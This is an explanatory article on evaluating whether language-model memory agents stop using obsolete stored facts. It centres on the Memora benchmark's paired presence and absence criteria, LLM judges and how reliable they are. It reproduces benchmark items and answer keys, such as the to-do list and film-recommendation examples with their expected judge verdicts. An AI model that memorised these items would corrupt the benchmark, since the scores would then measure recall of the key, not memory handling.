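# Forgetting-aware evaluation of memory in language-model agents

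## When does an agent's memory become obsolete?

A memory agent is a language model with a store that saves information from past conversations and retrieves it for later answers. ChatGPT and Claude both offer this kind of memory. A user can mention a diet or a deadline once, and the assistant can take it into account weeks later. But some of the saved information stops being true in the meantime. Forgetting-aware evaluation checks that each answer uses the information that is still true and does not use outdated information. *From Recall to Forgetting* (Uddin, Shubham and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier benchmarks mostly rewarded an answer for containing the right information and did not penalize outdated information alongside it. The paper introduces Memora, a benchmark that checks for both.

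### Why a model keeps nothing between sessions

A language model produces text from the text it receives, and by default nothing carries over from one conversation to the next. The system caches intermediate results during a conversation but, as Uddin and colleagues point out, discards them when the interaction ends. Talking to the model also does not change its weights, the numbers learned in training. So if a user says on Monday that they are vegetarian, the model has no record of it in a new conversation on Tuesday.

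Even within a single conversation, continuity comes from the software around the model. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Using the Messages API*, the interface to Claude is stateless by default, and the developer's program has to send the full conversation history with every request. A beta feature lets Anthropic's servers hold the conversation instead, but a thread expires five minutes after its last request. OpenAI also describes each text-generation request as independent and stateless. It offers stored conversations that last longer, but when a developer chains one response to the previous one, OpenAI still bills all the earlier text as input.

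One of the two usual remedies is to put past conversations, or sessions, into the prompt before the new question. This works until the history outgrows the context window, the maximum amount of text that one request can hold. Hu, Wang and McAuley (2025) note in *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* that earlier information must then be dropped. Context windows have grown a great deal, but Memora's three-month histories, which average 1,991 sessions per simulated user and about 16 turns per session, still overflowed those of the models that Uddin and colleagues tested. Even when a history fits, it contains both the old statement and the new one, and the model has to work out which of them holds.

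The other remedy is to write facts to a store and retrieve only some of them. Typically the software turns each stored fact into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same with each question and returns the few facts whose embeddings are closest to the question's. Commercial assistants combine the methods. Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes a search over past chats and a separate set of saved topics. Claude writes these topics as the user chats, so if a deadline changes in one conversation, it should be correct in the next.

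### One memory's life

The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu et al., 2025) divides the life of a memory into formation, evolution and retrieval. Mem0, a memory system that several later benchmarks test, illustrates each stage. Suppose a user says that a website redesign is due on March 15.

As Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025), in *Mem0*, describe it, a language model reads the new exchange together with a summary of the conversation and the ten messages before it, and writes out the facts worth keeping. The deadline is one of them. The system then looks up the ten stored memories most similar to this fact and passes everything to a language model, which chooses among four operations:

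- ADD creates a new memory when the store has no equivalent.
- UPDATE adds complementary detail to an existing memory.
- DELETE removes a memory that the new fact contradicts.
- NOOP leaves the store as it is.

The agent stores the March deadline with ADD. If the user repeats the deadline a week later, the agent should choose NOOP. If the client then moves the date to April 20, the April memory should replace the March one.

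Later still, the user asks when the redesign is due. The system retrieves the closest memories and puts them into the prompt of the answering model, the language model that writes the reply. That model has no other source for the date, so if retrieval returns only March 15, the reply will probably give March 15.

A memory store that only adds entries risks returning obsolete ones. Orogat and Mansour (2026) argue in *Is Agent Memory a Database?* that most current designs append new information and leave old entries unchanged. In their deadline example, "March 15" and "April 20" are both stored, and since both entries resemble the question, the search may return the wrong one. Murshed (2026) explains the general reason in *StaleBench*. A question about which team a player is on names the player, and so does every stored version of the fact, so a similarity search has no basis for preferring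 the current version.

A system can avoid this without destroying the old version. Chhikara and colleagues also built a variant of Mem0 that stores facts as a graph. When a new fact contradicts an old relationship, this variant marks the old one as invalid but keeps it. *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (2026) gives every version of a fact two time intervals: valid time, when the fact was true in the world, and transaction time, when the database held that version as its current record. An update closes the old version's transaction time and opens a new version, while a deletion closes both intervals, but neither physically removes anything from the database.

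According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), using two clocks lets a developer reconstruct what the agent believed on a given day and distinguish a fact that was later superseded from one that was false all along.

### Four ways for a fact to age

An agent's memory becomes obsolete when a later event replaces the stored information, withdraws it or makes it false. Many papers call such memory stale. Memory is valid if the stored information still holds when the user asks the question. Obsolete reuse occurs when an answer treats obsolete memory as current.

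*When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) gives a more exact definition: a memory is stale when the current record on the same matter withdraws what the memory states. Staleness therefore depends on both the memory and the current record. The memory's origin stays correct, because the user did say March 15, and its text does not change when it becomes obsolete, so inspecting that entry alone will not reveal the problem. The paper's experiment relies on this by giving the agent the same line of memory in two versions of the world, only one of which has a later record that overturns it.

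The simplest case is **replacement**, where a new value takes over from an old one. *MoM* (2026), a design for agent memory, gives the example of a runner whose personal best over five kilometres is 27:12 and who later mentions a new best of 25:50. The runner stated the old time as a plain fact and the new one only in passing, so a search for "5K PB" tends to return the old time. A replacement can also be reversed. In another of the paper's examples, a client's budget rises from $30,000 to $50,000, and a week later the user retracts the higher figure as an error. The $30,000 is then valid again, but a store that had overwritten it could not restore it.

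In a **withdrawal**, a user retracts an item without replacing it. One of Memora's simulated users praises Nicholas Ray's films in session 21, then reports in session 87 having outgrown the director's style, without naming a new favourite. A rule such as "trust the latest value" settles the runner's time, but here the latest value is still Ray unless the system has recorded the withdrawal as a separate event. Withdrawals can also be vague. *Text2Mem* (2025) considers a user who would rather not bring up anything about lunch "for now". This could be a request to delete the lunch memories, hide them or rank them lower, and it gives no end date. Existing systems handle it differently, and many ignore it.

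A later event can also **undermine** a fact. For example, an agent may have stored that a user cycles to work, and months later the user mentions a broken leg but never says they have stopped cycling. *STALE* (2026) is a benchmark for such memories, which a later observation invalidates without explicitly referring to them.

Last, **some facts remain true of the past** after they stop being current. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which announced a new memory system for ChatGPT in 2026, the system changes "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. The plan is obsolete, but the trip is a permanent fact about the user. Similarly, the runner's 27:12 is no longer the current best, but it is still the right answer to a question about the old one. Orogat and Mansour's conditions for a correct memory system require a response to give the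 latest value as current and include earlier values only when the question explicitly asks for history. Some systems label this difference in the memory store. According to *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (2026), A-TMA assigns each memory a current, historical or transition role.

Whether a memory is obsolete depends partly on the question being asked, so a label on the stored entry cannot settle it alone. It is also unclear how often memories become obsolete in ordinary use. In Memora's three-month histories, updates make up 18% of memory operations and deletions 19%, but those rates come from a simulator whose settings its designers chose. They show how heavily the benchmark tests changing information, but they are not evidence of how often real people change their minds.

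### What "forgetting" means here

In forgetting-aware evaluation, an agent forgets a fact when its answers stop treating that fact as current. The old entry may stay in the store indefinitely, as it does in a bitemporal database, as long as the agent does not present it as still true. Hu and colleagues use "selective forgetting" for the similar skill of revising, overwriting or removing stored information when contradictory evidence arrives. They define this skill by changes to the store but test it through the agent's answers. They give the agent a long series of facts in which a contradictory version follows each original, instruct it to prefer the later one, and then ask questions.

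The word has at least three other uses in this literature, and it is easy to slide between them.

An agent can lose information by accident, as when a conversation overflows the context window, or, less obviously, by rewriting its notes. Many agents revise their notes after every interaction. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports results that contradict the assumption that these revisions are at worst harmless. Agents that could choose whether to keep, delete or consolidate their records of past episodes kept them by default, and did better than agents that had to consolidate. These results mainly concern lessons about how to do tasks, so they may not fully apply to personal facts such as a deadline.

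Forgetting can also mean pruning a store to save space or cost. *Forgetful but Faithful* (Alqithami, 2025) compares six policies for a store with a fixed budget, including dropping the oldest memories, dropping the least recently used, and letting each memory's priority decay. Age is a poor guide to obsolescence, though. A food allergy recorded two years ago probably still holds, while this morning's lunch plan is obsolete by evening. Orogat and Mansour describe a store that evicts by age and drops the project deadline but keeps a note about lunch preferences, so the agent can only reply that it does not know the date.

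Finally, there is machine unlearning, which removes the influence of particular training examples from a model's weights. Alqithami contrasts it with the problem that agents face while running, where the question is what to do with memories that arrive during use. The user's deadline was never in the weights, so there is nothing there to unlearn. (Whether a deleted entry has really left the store is a separate question again.)

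### A to-do list over six sessions

Uddin and colleagues give a small example in their appendix that illustrates most of these ideas. A simulated user chats with an assistant and mentions the important facts in passing. In session 18, after some talk about mental efficiency, the user mentions needing to plan attendance at an academic conference. In session 23, after several questions about neural networks, the user says they need to visit the university library. At the end of session 25, the user leaves to prepare lecture materials for a class.

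The user then completes two of the tasks. By session 29, the user has taken care of the library visit and no longer needs to track it. By session 31, the user has finished planning the conference. In session 42, the user asks for the current to-do list.

The correct answer has one item, the lecture materials. It comes from Memora's memory trace, the benchmark's record of what each session added, changed or deleted. Here the trace holds three additions and two deletions. The agent under test has no access to the trace, only to the full conversation history, including sessions unrelated to tasks.

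The two completed tasks are withdrawals, since no new task replaces either of them, but the user words them differently. The remark about the library is close to an instruction to edit the list. The remark about the conference only shares good news, so the agent has to infer that a finished task should be removed from the list. The records of both tasks are still accurate about the past. If the user had asked what they had finished lately, the correct answer would have been the library and the conference, not the lecture materials.

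An agent that replies with all three tasks has found the one that is still open but has also reused two obsolete ones. Memora checks the reply with one yes-or-no question per task, such as whether the reply mentions visiting the library. Language models called judges read the reply and answer the questions. Benchmarks use judges because an answer can refer to the same task in many ways, and a program that looks for exact phrases would miss other wordings.

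## Why can high accuracy hide obsolete memory?

Accuracy is the share of questions that an agent answers correctly. Most memory benchmarks check each answer against a reference answer, a short text that contains the right information. For the website redesign, the reference answer would be "April 20". It does not mention March 15, so the benchmark's method of comparison determines whether an agent loses credit for including that outdated date.

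### Three answers to one question

Suppose a user asks three agents when the redesign is due. One replies "April 20" and another replies "March 15". The third has both dates in its store and replies "March 15 and April 20", as if the project had two deadlines.

Benchmarks commonly score such replies in one of four ways:

- Exact match gives a point only if the answer and the reference are the same text.
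- Substring match gives the point if the reference appears anywhere in the answer.
- Word-overlap F1 gives partial credit for shared words. As *MGRetrieval* (2026) explains, it is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, or 2PR / (P + R). Here P is the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference, and R is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer.
- A judge receives the question, the reference and the answer, and decides whether the answer is correct.

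A judge's verdict depends on its instructions. The verdicts in the last column below follow from the instructions that LongMemEval, a widely used memory benchmark, uses for questions about changed facts.

| Reply | Exact match | Substring match | Word-overlap F1 | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "April 20" | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | correct |
| "March 15 and April 20" | 0 | 1 | 0.57 | correct |
| "March 15" | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | incorrect |

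Two of the methods give the mixed reply full credit, and F1 gives it more than half. Only exact match rejects it, but the March date is not the reason, since exact match would also reject "It is due on April 20".

F1 has a similar problem. "It is due on April 20" scores 0.50 because only two of its six words are in the reference. The mixed reply scores higher because it has five words. F1 lowers the score for every extra word, and an obsolete date lowers it no more than harmless filler does. An old value can even get partial credit if it shares words with the new one. If the deadline had moved from April 6 to April 20, the reply "April 6" would also score 0.50.

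Researchers have turned to judges partly because chat assistants rarely answer in two words. *Where to Look and What to Use* (2026) describes a question about how many doctor's appointments someone had in March, for which the reference answer was "2". The system replied that there were two doctors and described each of them, which earned an F1 of 7.7 out of 100. *Locomo-Plus* (2026) argues more broadly that text-matching scores increasingly reflect how a model writes instead of what it has retained.

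A judge that can recognise a correct answer in any wording still needs a rule for old information. *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) prints its judge instructions in full. Under them, an answer that gives some previous information along with the update is correct as long as the updated answer is the required one. This keeps the judge from failing a helpful reply such as "April 20, moved from March 15" for mentioning March. But the rule also passes a reply that gives the new date and then plans the work around the old one.

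A better judge model would not fix this. Wu and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-4o, on 60 answers to questions about changed facts and found all 60 verdicts correct. The judge applied its instructions reliably, but those instructions did not cover the reuse of obsolete memory. The judge prompt in *PACMI* (2026) has separate questions about whether the answer is correct and whether it uses stale memory as if it were current.

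### Obsolete answers that passed

Substring match has accepted obsolete answers in FactConsolidation, the selective-forgetting test in MemoryAgentBench. In this test, Hu and colleagues ask agents to prefer the later of two contradictory facts. The earlier fact in each pair is true and the later one is invented, so the agent must answer only from the numbered statements it receives, not from real-world knowledge. The histories run from roughly 6,000 to 262,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

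In one history, for example, an early statement is that Pierre Beaumarchais wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*, and a later one is that Thomas Kyd wrote it, so the correct answer is Kyd. Some questions need one such fact, while others need a chain of them, such as where a person's spouse died. Hu and colleagues score answers by substring match because most are short names.

*When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues, 2026) describes a manual review of two Qwen models' outputs on this test. One question asked which sport has a position called flanker. The current value was "rugby" and the obsolete value was "rugby union". The model answered "rugby union", and the official score counted this obsolete answer as correct because it contains the word "rugby".

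They also found two mixed answers that counted as correct because they contained the reference text, even though each rejected the current value in favour of the old one. Asked who wrote *Our Mutual Friend*, the model replied "Charles Darwin (incorrect, replaced by Charles Dickens)", although Darwin is the current answer in the test's invented history. Asked for the capital of France, it gave Harare, the current value, but then dismissed it and ended on Paris.

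These errors barely changed the results. Correcting the rugby case lowers the two scores it affects from 69 to 68 and from 58 to 57 out of 100. But the prompt told the models to return the shortest possible answer and not to explain, which left little room for mixed answers. Mixed answers should be more common from a personal assistant, which usually writes whole sentences and often adds advice. Substring match can also be too strict, as when it rejected "goalie" because the reference was "goaltender".

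### What accuracy does catch

All four methods give "March 15" no credit. If a question has one current value and the agent gives only the old one, the answer counts as wrong under ordinary accuracy, at least when the two values don't overlap the way "rugby" and "rugby union" do. FactConsolidation relies on this, and it was hard for 2025 systems. No system in Hu and colleagues' main comparison got more than 7% right on the questions that chain several facts.

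Accuracy does not give the reason for a wrong answer, though. The agent may have used the old value, guessed, or declined to answer. *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) therefore measures how often a model acts on the stale value separately from how often it is right. It can do so without a judge, because every item calls for a single constrained action and the designers know in advance what the stale value is. (Scores for the retrieval step can mislead as well. Murshed found that they can rank memory policies in the wrong order.)

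Obsolete memory can more easily go unpenalized when the answer is a list. In the earlier example, the user's to-do list should contain only the lecture materials, but the agent also lists the library visit and the conference. For most question types, the judge must fail an answer that contains only a subset of the required information under LongMemEval's instructions, which have no matching rule for extra items. An agent can therefore pass after adding two finished tasks, although it would fail for omitting an open one. A careful judge might object to the extra tasks anyway, but the result then depends on the judge's discretion.

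Open-ended requests are even harder to evaluate. The user who has outgrown Nicholas Ray's films might ask for something to watch tonight. Hundreds of films would be good suggestions, so no reference answer could list them all. The user also named no new favourite, so an evaluator learns from the change only that the agent should not recommend Ray's films. A reference answer describes what a reply should contain and has no natural place for such an exclusion.

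### What the earlier benchmarks asked

A scoring method that does not account for obsolete memory does little harm if nothing in the test becomes obsolete. Very little information became obsolete in the best-known earlier benchmarks.

Maharana, Lee and colleagues introduced LoCoMo in *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (2024). They had language-model agents play two people with set personalities and a timeline of life events, and human annotators then checked and edited the conversations for consistency. The tasks include answering questions, summarising events and continuing a dialogue that contains images. Maharana and colleagues score the question answering by F1, as does *Evaluating Long-Term Memory for Long-Context Question Answering* (2025).

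The version of LoCoMo that researchers now use has 10 conversations, with about 27 sessions each, and 1,986 questions. Many studies leave out the adversarial questions and score the remaining 1,540. According to *AMA* (2026), 841 of these need a single fact, 282 combine several facts, 321 concern time and 96 draw on outside knowledge. LoCoMo has no category for changed facts, so it has no special rule for scoring them. Wu and colleagues' comparison of benchmarks also marks LoCoMo as not testing knowledge updates.

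LongMemEval was partly a response to this gap. About 16% of its 500 questions test whether the agent has noticed a change in the user's life. One example asks where the user went on their most recent family trip. An earlier session mentions Hawaii and a later one Paris, so the answer is Paris. Human experts wrote the final questions and split each answer into pieces of evidence. A language model playing the user then mentioned each piece in passing, for instance by asking for help with car insurance instead of announcing a new car. LongMemEval hides these sessions among unrelated ones, in histories of about 115,000 or 1.5 million tokens.

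This tests updating directly, but with few competing versions. The designers chose the unrelated sessions to avoid conflicts with the evidence. In the trip example, Hawaii is the only old value that could appear in the answer, and the judge's rule allows it to appear beside Paris.

PersonaMem, from 2025, uses multiple-choice questions to test whether a model can follow a user's changing characteristics and preferences over a long history. Choosing an option that reflects an old preference counts as an error. Because the model selects an answer instead of writing one, it can't mix old and new preferences in its response. But a model that would have mixed them in its own words may still recognise the best option when it sees the choices side by side.

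Uddin and colleagues found that 94% of questions in LoCoMo and 85% in LongMemEval need evidence from no more than two past sessions. They also counted the updates or deletions that happen before a question. The average is 0 in LoCoMo, 2.0 in LongMemEval and 1.2 in PersonaMem, compared with 14.8 in Memora's three-month histories. LongMemEval's maximum is also 2.0, so its average presumably covers only the questions about changed facts. The average over all 500 questions would be much lower.

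Uddin and colleagues made these counts to argue for their own benchmark, but others have drawn a similar conclusion. *STALE* argues that earlier personalisation benchmarks, including PersonaMem, mainly test whether an agent can recover past information. That ability is worth testing, but a high LoCoMo score is not evidence that an agent handles changed facts well. LoCoMo is still in regular use. For example, *LycheeMemory V2* (August 2026) reports results on both LoCoMo and LongMemEval.

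### Two earlier ways to penalise outdated content

Researchers in neighbouring fields had already built tests that an answer could fail for being outdated. *FreshLLMs* (Vu, Iyyer and colleagues, 2023) introduced one of these, FreshQA, which has 600 questions that test whether language models' knowledge of the world is up to date. Some of the answers almost never change, while others, such as the latest winner of the Spiel des Jahres award, change within a year. Some questions rest on a false premise, which the model has to point out.

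Vu and colleagues marked every response twice. In relaxed marking, they judged the main answer and accepted outdated or invented details that did not significantly affect it. In strict marking, they required every claim to be factual and up to date. Even in relaxed marking, additional information must not contradict the main answer, so "March 15 and April 20" should fail both times. A reply that gives April 20 but also names a contact who has since left the client's company would pass relaxed marking and fail strict marking.

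The choice of marking standard made a large difference. Among the models that Vu and colleagues tested in April 2023, without access to search, the best overall accuracy was 46.4% under relaxed marking and 32.0% under strict marking. Two of the researchers independently marked 100 answers and agreed on 99% under the relaxed rules and 96% under the strict ones.

However, the gap between the two scores also includes errors unrelated to obsolete information. Strict marking penalises any false claim, including details that were never true, and some models lost points for stray formatting symbols. In addition, FreshQA tests facts about the world that a model learned in training, whereas a memory agent must track what one user has told it.

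The other forerunner comes from dialogue state tracking, an older task in which a program follows a conversation, such as one about booking a hotel. After each turn, the program fills in a form with slots such as area and price range. The standard measure is joint goal accuracy. *Mismatch between Multi-turn Dialogue and its Evaluation Metric in Dialogue State Tracking* (2022) defines it as scoring a turn 1 if the predicted form is identical to the correct one and 0 otherwise.

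Suppose a user asks for a hotel in the centre and then switches to the north. If the program leaves "centre" in the area slot, the whole turn scores 0, even if every other slot is right. The measure can also cover requests that the user withdraws. *TripPy* (2020) notes that a program has to predict "none" for a slot without a value, so a leftover "centre" would fail the turn if the correct form no longer had a value for the area. *Oh My Mistake!* (2021) used the same measure to study conversations in which users change their minds.

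Joint goal accuracy is strict enough to catch every leftover value, but it can misrepresent overall performance. The form accumulates over the conversation, so one uncorrected mistake makes every later turn fail. In a standard test set of 999 dialogues, the *Mismatch* paper found 642 that ended on a score of 0, most of which first went wrong near the beginning.

Scoring each slot separately is too lenient. *Cross-lingual Intermediate Fine-tuning improves Dialogue State Tracking* (2021) gives the example of a form with 135 slots, of which 130 are correctly empty, three are correctly filled and two are wrong. Slot accuracy is then 133/135, or about 98%, although two of the five values that matter are wrong. The survey *Do you follow me?* (2022) describes a compromise called flexible goal accuracy, which is more lenient about errors that began in an earlier turn. This also reduces the penalty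 for obsolete memory, because a leftover value is an error of that kind.

These measures all depend on the form, which has one place for each value. A program can therefore find a leftover value by comparing two entries, though *TripPy* still had to accept both spellings, "centre" and "center". A memory agent replies in prose, where an old value can appear anywhere and in any wording. To check a reply for obsolete memory, an evaluator has to specify beforehand which old values to look for.

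## How do paired criteria work?

Working out exactly which memories have become obsolete is hard from finished conversations, so Uddin and colleagues first plan what a simulated user will mention, change and take back, and then generate the conversations. From the same plan, they derive two kinds of yes-or-no check for each question. A presence criterion checks that an answer contains a particular piece of valid memory, and an absence criterion checks that it leaves out a particular piece of obsolete memory.

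### The answer key comes first

Memora has ten personas, which are simulated users with a profession and tastes to match. The software engineer likes science fiction and electronic music, for example, while the sales manager likes action films and rock. The benchmark tracks three types of memory about each persona:

- Preferences concern films, books, music and travel.
- Activities include food expenses, step counts, to-do items and calendar events, as well as work documents such as emails and meeting notes.
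- Goals are food budgets and daily step targets, which change less often than the rest.

A simulator goes through the persona's sessions in order. In each one, it adds, updates or deletes an entry in the persona's memory, or changes nothing. To keep the history coherent, the simulator cannot delete an entry that does not exist, and it can only add to records such as step counts, though it can revise or remove a preference. It builds the memory trace by saving the full state of the memory before and after every session.

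| | Weekly | Monthly | Quarterly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions per persona | 155 | 615 | 1,991 |
| Memory operations per persona | 103 | 374 | 1,171 |
| Questions | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| Criteria | 749 | 1,421 | 4,884 |
| Criteria per question | 5.0 | 9.5 | 16.3 |

In total, there are 600 questions and 7,054 criteria, more than two thirds of them for the quarterly histories. Between a third and two fifths of the sessions change nothing in memory. The personas talk to their assistant more than 20 times a day, which is probably far more than most people do.

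Language models then write each session as a dialogue between a user and an assistant. The software chooses a sequence of moves: an opening, some general conversation, the user's mention of the fact, and a closing. This is why the academic in the to-do example talks about mental efficiency before bringing up a conference.

The models do not always follow the plan. They may leave out the fact or invent a plausible detail that the trace lacks, and either error would make the answer key wrong. So three language models check each finished conversation, including whether the user stated the deletion and whether it concerned the right entry. If any of them rejects the conversation, the software describes the problem and generates the whole conversation again, up to a fixed number of attempts. Human annotators also read 5% of the conversations for each persona and reject the entire batch if they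 find that it departs from the trace.

Expert-written reference answers can be unreliable, even though they may seem easier to produce. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, audited 98 clinicians' notes against consultation transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. They instead built their own answer key from the transcripts, whereas Memora's key exists before any transcript does.

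However, the simulator can only produce changes that it can record as an addition, an update or a deletion. The checking models must also confirm that the user expressed the change, so they tend to filter out conversations in which the user only implies it.

### From the trace to the criteria

Memora derives paired criteria for three tasks from the trace entries relevant to each question. Entries that still hold give presence criteria, and entries that the user has replaced or deleted give absence criteria.

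**Remembering** questions ask for stored information, such as a to-do list or a document the user has been drafting.

**Recommending** questions ask for a suggestion that fits the user's current tastes. The user who outgrew Nicholas Ray's films also said in session 67 that they liked the actor James Stewart, and in session 103 that they now preferred Joan Crawford. In session 132 they asked for a classic film to watch that night. The answer should reflect the preference for Crawford but not the earlier ones for Ray or Stewart.

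The switch from Stewart to Crawford is a replacement, so it produces one criterion of each kind. Ray's withdrawal produces only an absence criterion. Any film that fits Crawford and avoids Stewart and Ray would pass.

The paper's own sample reply recommends *Mildred Pierce* and mentions James Stewart to explain that the user has been moving away from him. A judge that applies the criteria too literally could count the mention against the agent, even though the reply handles the change correctly.

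**Reasoning** questions require the agent to combine several entries. In one example, a user sets a goal of 7,500 steps a day, reports a step count in seven different sessions, then asks how their step history is looking. The three presence criteria require the answer to mention the goal, compare it with the average of 10,321 steps, and indicate that the user met it. There is no absence criterion because nothing in this history has become obsolete. If the user had raised the goal to 10,000, there would presumably be an absence criterion for the old figure.

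The step example also shows that presence criteria can require more than the user requested. The user never asked for an average. An agent that replied "You've beaten your goal every time" would be right but would satisfy only one of the three criteria.

### Marking the to-do list

By the time the academic asks for their to-do list, only the lecture materials are left. Memora asks the judges three questions about the reply:

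- Does it mention preparing lecture materials? The expected answer is yes.
- Does it mention planning to attend the conference? The expected answer is no.
- Does it mention visiting the university library? The expected answer is no.

The first is a presence criterion and the other two are absence criteria. The share of presence criteria that an answer satisfies is its memory presence accuracy (MPA), and the share of absence criteria is its forgetting absence accuracy (FAA). Here is how five possible replies would score:

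| Reply | MPA | FAA |
|---|---|---|
| "You still need to prepare your lecture materials." | 1/1 | 2/2 |
| "Lecture materials and the library visit." | 1/1 | 1/2 |
| "Lecture materials, the library visit and the conference." | 1/1 | 0/2 |
| "Just the library visit." | 0/1 | 1/2 |
| "Your list is empty." | 0/1 | 2/2 |

Neither share is enough alone. An agent that lists every task the user has ever mentioned gets a perfect MPA without keeping track of anything. An agent with no memory at all gets a perfect FAA, because it has no old tasks to bring up. "Your list is empty" scores as well on forgetting as the correct reply does, and so would a refusal to answer. Only the first reply in the table satisfies all three criteria. (Memora's overall score, FAMA, combines the two shares.)

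Paired criteria measure the use of valid and obsolete memory, but they can miss fabrication. If the agent answered "Prepare your lecture materials and renew your passport", it would satisfy all three criteria, even though the user never mentioned a passport. The trace has no entry for the invented task, so there is no criterion for it. Catching fabrication requires another test.

### One question at a time

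The three judges are GPT-4.1 from OpenAI, Claude Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic and Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google. Each judge receives the agent's answer and a single question, but not the conversation history, so it never has to work out which facts are current. It returns yes or no with a confidence score and a short explanation, and the majority decides. If none of the three returns a usable verdict, the criterion counts as failed.

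This is a much narrower task than that of LongMemEval's judge, which has to decide whether a whole answer is correct. It is also laborious, requiring three verdicts on each of 7,054 criteria, or 21,162 for every system tested.

There is some evidence that asking a judge about each criterion separately is worth the extra requests. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 2,458 single-criterion checks that people had labelled. Every judge became less accurate, often by more than ten points, when one request contained four or five criteria about a long coding session. For research reports, which are much shorter, the changes were small and mixed. Most replies from a memory agent are shorter still, so Memora might lose little accuracy by grouping its questions, but nobody appears to have tested this.

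The wording of the question also affects the scores. Uddin and colleagues tell the judges to accept paraphrases and indirect references. This makes presence criteria easier to meet and absence criteria harder, because a judge that recognises facts in other words will find more of both the current facts and the obsolete ones. A judge that leans towards "yes" would therefore raise MPA and lower FAA.

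Other benchmarks word their prohibitions differently. In *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026), the judge must decide whether the response satisfies the criterion. Under the prompt's instructions, a prohibition passes only if the forbidden element is absent, so the judge has to record an absence as a pass. In *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of legal tasks, a response "meets" a negative criterion when it contains the fault. The prompt contains long, repeated explanations of this, presumably because judges can get it backwards.

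Memora's judges avoid this problem because they only report whether the answer mentions something. The software then compares their verdict with the expected one. A question's wording can still hint at the expected verdict, as in the conference question, which refers to a "deleted task".

### How often the judges agree with people

Uddin and colleagues compared the judges' majority verdicts with those of three human annotators on 100 criteria. They chose 25 criteria for each way the three judges could vote.

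| Judges' votes | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Three yes | 96.0% |
| Two yes, one no | 82.7% |
| One yes, two no | 82.7% |
| Three no | 92.0% |
| Overall | 88.3% |

Split votes make up half of this sample but a much smaller part of the benchmark, so the overall figure probably understates how often the judges would agree with people on a typical criterion. If nine votes in ten were unanimous, for instance, the same results would imply about 93% agreement.

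The annotators agreed with one another on 93% to 95% of the criteria. Two people who answered at random would also agree fairly often, so researchers usually report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance, given how often each annotator says yes. If two annotators each say yes half the time, they should agree on 50% of the criteria by chance. If they actually agree on 95%, kappa is (0.95 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.90. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect.

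Kappa was between 0.86 and 0.90 for the pairs of annotators, and above 0.80 for every pair of judges at all three history lengths. Neither range measures how well the judges agree with people, but Genies' *When Memory Spans Months*, a post by the company behind Memora, attaches the annotators' range to the 88.3% agreement between judges and people. The sample was designed so that the judges' majority said yes to exactly half of the criteria, which makes the agreement expected by chance 50% and the kappa for 88.3% about 0.77. That is respectable, but lower than the annotators' agreement with one another.

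A larger gap in the validation is that Uddin and colleagues do not report agreement separately for absence criteria. Readers can't work it out from the table, because three "no" votes mean either that the agent failed a presence criterion or that it passed an absence criterion, and the 92.0% combines both cases. The judges could be noticeably worse at one kind of criterion without it showing in these results. The groups are also so small that one criterion can change a group's figure by four percentage points.

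### Three judges, but how many opinions?

High agreement between judges is reassuring only if they don't make the same mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured shared errors among judges that choose the better of two responses. Three strong models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each right about 92% of the time on one test set, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

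The effective number of judges is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is their average correlation. For these three models, it is 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4. A unanimous vote by the three judges is therefore much weaker evidence than three independent votes would be, even though the models come from different companies.

Peng and colleagues' results are more encouraging and come from a task closer to Memora's. Three leading models checked single criteria, and their sets of errors overlapped by an average of 16.1% for research reports and 20.6% for coding. A majority vote could therefore correct many of the errors. The overlap is still higher than chance would produce, since judges that each erred independently on about 8% of the research checks would share fewer errors.

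Clearer wording does not necessarily fix shared errors either. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had a language model rewrite the parts of a scoring guide on which five judges disagreed most. On a set of news summaries, the judges' agreement with one another then rose by 0.069 on a chance-corrected scale, but their agreement with human experts did not detectably change. On two other datasets, neither kind of agreement met the standard for improvement that Han and Kim had set in advance.

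These studies used other tasks and mostly other models, so their figures do not apply directly to Memora. But the studies are a good reason to rely more on Memora's 100 human-checked criteria than on the kappa between its judges.

### Can a judge verify that something is absent?

Recent results from *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) look worrying for absence criteria. Fu and colleagues removed about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and code changes, then gave 14 language models both versions and asked which lines were missing. Two of the models are also judges in Memora. GPT-4.1 scored 49.3 out of 100, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 63.6 without extended reasoning. When Fu and colleagues instead inserted lines that didn't belong, the three models they tested scored about 99 on poetry and at least 86 on code.

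They suspect the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates parts of a text to one another, because an omitted line leaves nothing to attend to. Marking each gap with a placeholder improved the scores considerably, which fits this explanation.

Fox and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in judges of clinical notes. They made pairs of notes that differed by one error and measured how often a judge gave the flawed note the lower score, where 0.5 is chance. Across eight judge designs, the rate was 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was added or altered content, but 0.50 to 0.63 when it was a missing fact.

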